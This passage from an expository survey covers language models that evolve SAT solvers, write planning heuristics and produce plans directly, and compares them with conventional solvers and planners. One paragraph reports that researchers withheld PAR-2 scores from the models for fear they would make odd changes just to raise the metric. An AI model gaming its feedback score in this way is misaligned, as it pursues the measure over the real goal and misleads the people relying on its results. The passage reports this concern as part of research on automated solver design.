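AutoModSAT had the best score on eight of the 11 sets but did much worse than the tuned Kissat on Zamkeller. None of AutoModSAT's seven functions controls simplification, but switching simplification off by hand closed only part of the gap, because the starting solver is weak on these formulas. The scores probably overstate AutoModSAT's performance, because the search for better code used the same formulas as the final comparison. In separate tests, the new solvers worked on unseen formulas from the same family but did not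 transfer well to other families.

The original solver decided when to restart by comparing the quality of recently learned clauses with the long-term average. One of the new functions also uses such a comparison to decide how far back to go when restarting. If recent clauses are more than 20% worse than usual, it starts over. If they are slightly worse, it keeps half the decision levels, and otherwise it removes only one level.

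### Rewriting whole solvers

In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) let language models edit entire solvers. Their system, SATLUTION, started with five solvers from the 2024 SAT Competition. In each of 70 cycles, one Claude model planned changes and another made them. Each new version had to pass tests of its solutions and proofs before it ran on the 400 formulas of the 2024 competition, and the results guided the next cycle.

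The three best evolved solvers solved 347, 345 and 344 of the held-out formulas from the 2025 competition, while the official winner and runner-up solved 334 and 331 on the same computers. Yu and colleagues present this as a victory over human-designed solvers, although the developers of the 2025 winner, AE-Kissat-MAB, had also used a language model, combined with an evolving population of variants, to improve its code. In the official run, AE-Kissat-MAB solved 327 formulas and the runner-up solved 321. This margin is narrower than SATLUTION's, but the official run is arguably a better test because it took place in the competition itself.

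SATLUTION depended heavily on human-written rules for changing a solver safely. In a 20-cycle trial without them, seven versions failed and eight were much slower. When the models' feedback was mainly the number of formulas a version had solved, they improved its performance on formulas without solutions. Once the feedback also included PAR-2 scores, their changes focused on finding solutions faster. Yu and colleagues withheld those scores until after cycle 33 because they feared the models would make odd changes just to improve the scores.

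### A new solver for every family

Green and colleagues went further by having a coding agent, based on GPT-5.6 Sol, write a separate solver from scratch for each of the 189 families, which they call *hyperspecialization*. The agent received 80% of a family's formulas and could submit up to ten versions of its solver to find out how fast they ran. The other 20% were kept for testing. Each solver was compared with whichever of the last four competition winners had done best on the family's training formulas.

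On the test formulas, the specialist was faster in 121 families. The typical speedup (the geometric mean over all families) was 12-fold, or 5-fold including the time to check the answers. The drop is so large because some specialists quickly produce proofs that take a long time to verify. In one family, the specialist was 917 times faster than its opponent before checking time was included, but almost four times slower afterward. A specialist cost $37 on average and took an hour and a half to build.

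Many specialists identify the problem that the formula encodes and solve that problem instead. One recognizes formulas about placing rooks on a chessboard and proves that there are more rooks than the rows can hold. An ordinary SAT solver would have to work through this pigeonhole argument one clause at a time. Only 16% of the specialists relied on conflict-driven clause learning alone. According to Green and colleagues, the agents drew on the existing literature and wrote fast code rather than inventing new algorithms.

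A specialist can do badly on problems unlike those in its training set. In one family of graph-colouring problems, the test set included a formula with its variables renamed and its clauses reordered, and the training set contained nothing like it. The specialist's score was about 10,000 times worse than the opponent's with that formula included, and 14 times better without it.

Nearly all the specialists (97%) check whether a formula has the expected structure, and most stop quickly if it doesn't. This makes them easy to combine into the "big switch" that Feigenbaum and colleagues proposed in 1970, with a general solver for everything else. Green and colleagues built a general solver from more than a hundred earlier specialists. It won the SAT track of the 2026 competition, which apparently ranks solvers on formulas that have solutions, while satsuma and Kissat won overall.

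### Heuristics for one planning domain

In 2025, Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp introduced a simple method for generating planning heuristics with a language model. They give the model a PDDL domain file, two example problems and sample heuristics for other domains. It writes 25 heuristics in Python, and the planner keeps the one that solves the most training problems. *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning* (Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp, 2026) reports a rerun of this method with Gemini 3.1 Pro on 900 test problems from ten domains. Most of these problems were much larger than the training problems. The method solved 573 of them, while the FF heuristic solved 298 in the same planner.

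They then replaced the score with more specific feedback. A checker looks for a state that can be reached by moves that each lower the estimate, but from which no move lowers it further. If it finds one, it shows the model that state and the estimates for its neighbours, and the model tries again.

For example, suppose block 1 is on block 2, block 3 is on block 4, and the goal is to swap blocks 1 and 3. One heuristic counted two actions for each misplaced block, which gave an estimate of 4. Picking up either block raised the estimate to 5, because the heuristic added a penalty for the other block being in the way only after that move, so every first move looked like a mistake. The corrected heuristic includes the penalty for the two blocks obstructing each other from the start and estimates 6, so picking up either block now lowers the estimate.

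With these heuristics, simple hill climbing solved 623 of the 900 problems on average. It got stuck only once in 2,700 runs, and the other failures were all timeouts. The model needed an average of 3.4 attempts per domain instead of 25. When the researchers told the model only which problem it had failed to solve and how much searching it had done, hill climbing solved 412.

### A heuristic for every domain

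All of these heuristics work in a single domain. In May 2026 Gestrin and Seipp reported the first heuristics written by language models that work in any domain and outperform hand-designed ones. Each experiment began with a C++ version of either FF or the "blind" heuristic, which only distinguishes goal states from all others.

In each of 320 rounds, one of three language models received an existing heuristic, along with some of the best so far, and wrote a new version. The system tested the new version with greedy best-first search on 100 problems from ten domains. A quarter of the score depended on how many problems it solved and the rest on how fast it solved them. To preserve variety, the system grouped heuristics by speed and accuracy and kept the best in each group, so a fast, crude heuristic did not compete with a slow, accurate one.

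The test consisted of 720 problems from eight other domains, with 30 minutes for each:

| Heuristic | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Best evolved from the blind heuristic | 368 |
| Best evolved from FF | 352 |
| h_add | 352 |
| FF | 350 |
| Blind | 116 |

Gestrin and Seipp compared 19 hand-designed heuristics, and h_add was the strongest. The lead of 16 problems is real but small, and they chose the winning heuristic after seeing the test results.

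The nine runs that started from the blind heuristic gave less consistent results than the nine that started from FF, but three of them achieved better training scores than any of the FF runs. This is probably because a weak starting heuristic leaves room for very different ideas, while changes to FF mostly make it faster.

The winner, however, is a version of FF. The models did not receive FF's code in that run, so the method must have come from their training text. Their instructions also described the planner's ready-made tools for relaxed problems, so they had a good deal of help even with the blind start.

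The winning heuristic adds a penalty to FF's estimate whenever two actions in the relaxed plan change the same variable. In the earlier truck example, FF's relaxed plan includes drives from A to both B and C. The new heuristic penalizes this and adds a further amount for each goal not yet achieved. Its estimate is 12, although the true value is 5. Overestimating doesn't hurt greedy search, which only needs to put states in a good order, but it means the heuristic can't be used to guarantee optimal plans.

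Phung and colleagues kept that guarantee by having a language model write a program that chooses the patterns for pattern databases, since any choice of patterns gives an admissible heuristic. The starting program put each goal in its own pattern, and the feedback was the amount of search and time used on 129 training problems per domain. On 30 test problems in each of seven domains, the evolved programs equalled or beat the best standard method in five domains. They solved 61 problems in total, compared with 75 for the best standard method, because they did very badly in an elevator domain where small patterns work well.

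Heuristics may have less to add in hierarchical planning, where people have already written methods for breaking tasks down. Meneguzzi, Buchweitz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, had nine language models write Python heuristics for seven domains. For each domain, they picked a model and a search algorithm using only the smallest problem. This solved 143 of 180 problems, compared with 132 and 130 for the same planner's standard heuristics. Taking the best result from any model on each problem raised the total to 155, about the same as the 153 of the leading planner PANDA, but nobody could make that choice in advance. Only 482 of the 928 generated heuristics solved even one problem.

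### Language models as planners

A language model can also write the plan itself, without a planner. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, tested this on 360 newly generated problems from eight domains. The largest blocks problems had 477 blocks, and some plans had more than 1,000 steps. The models received the PDDL files and could not use tools. The program VAL checked every plan. The conventional planners had 30 minutes and one processor core per problem.

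The researchers also replaced all the names of objects, facts and actions with random strings to find out how much the models relied on familiar words. The table compares Gemini 3.1 Pro with Scorpion Maidu, the strongest conventional planner in the test, on 45 problems in each domain.

| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, disguised names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 34 | 31 |
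| Childsnack (making and serving sandwiches) | 23 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile (painting a floor) | 21 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic (operating an elevator) | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers | 31 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban | 22 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner | 30 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport | 33 | 30 | 34 |
| **Total** | **234** | **245** | **231** |

GPT-5 solved 205 problems, about as many as LAMA (204), but only 152 with disguised names. GPT-3.5 had solved none.

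Language models and planners are good at different things. In Spanner, a worker walks down a one-way corridor and has to collect enough single-use spanners to tighten all the nuts at the end. A heuristic that ignores delete lists treats one spanner as enough for every nut, so picking up more doesn't improve its estimate. LAMA, which relies partly on such a heuristic, solved only 15 of the 45 problems. A person who understands the task would pick up every spanner, and three of the language models solved all 45 problems.

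Gemini's reasoning showed that it regularly identified four of the eight domains, including Sokoban, from their structure even when the names were disguised. In the other four, disguising the names made it solve only seven fewer problems in total, so recall of familiar domains can't be the main explanation for its success. It did use known methods, and in Blocksworld, for example, it often began by putting every block on the table.

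Even when language models produce plans as good as a conventional planner's, they use much more computing power. A conventional planner often needs only seconds on one core, while the models run on clusters of specialized processors. A language model also can't guarantee that its plan works, that it will find a plan if one exists, or that its plan is the shortest. VAL can check whether a plan works, but it can't provide the other two guarantees.

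### Human ingredients and machine specialists

These results suggest that building heuristics by hand was a temporary stage. The teams in the 2002 planning competition had about two months to encode their knowledge, whereas an agent can now produce a fast solver for a family of SAT formulas in an afternoon. Machines have also improved on the best general heuristics, but the improved versions so far solve only about 4 or 5% more problems.

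On the other hand, all these systems used a great deal of human work. SATLUTION began with five leading solvers, the best evolved planning heuristic was a variation on FF, and people supplied the benchmarks and the programs that check the answers. This is weak evidence that machines can only recombine what people give them, because people also build on earlier work, as FF did on Graphplan and HSP. The algorithm that OpenAI's system used to disprove the Exponential Time Hypothesis was new, even if it is useless in practice.

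A more serious qualification is that knowing the domain in advance helped far more than any improvement to the general heuristic. Gestrin and Seipp's 720 test problems are also in the set that Pereira and colleagues used. On those problems, the heuristics written for single domains solved 489 with the original method and about 525 with the checker's feedback, with five minutes per problem in a slow planner written in Python. The best evolved general heuristic solved 368 in half an hour.

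But a person no longer has to do the specializing. Pereira and colleagues used the same instructions, checker and planner for every domain and changed only the domain file and the examples. Users still need enough similar problems. In simulations by Green and colleagues, building a specialized solver was the best choice for most SAT families, regardless of computer size, only when there were more than 2,000 formulas to solve. With just a few formulas, it was usually better to run an existing general solver.
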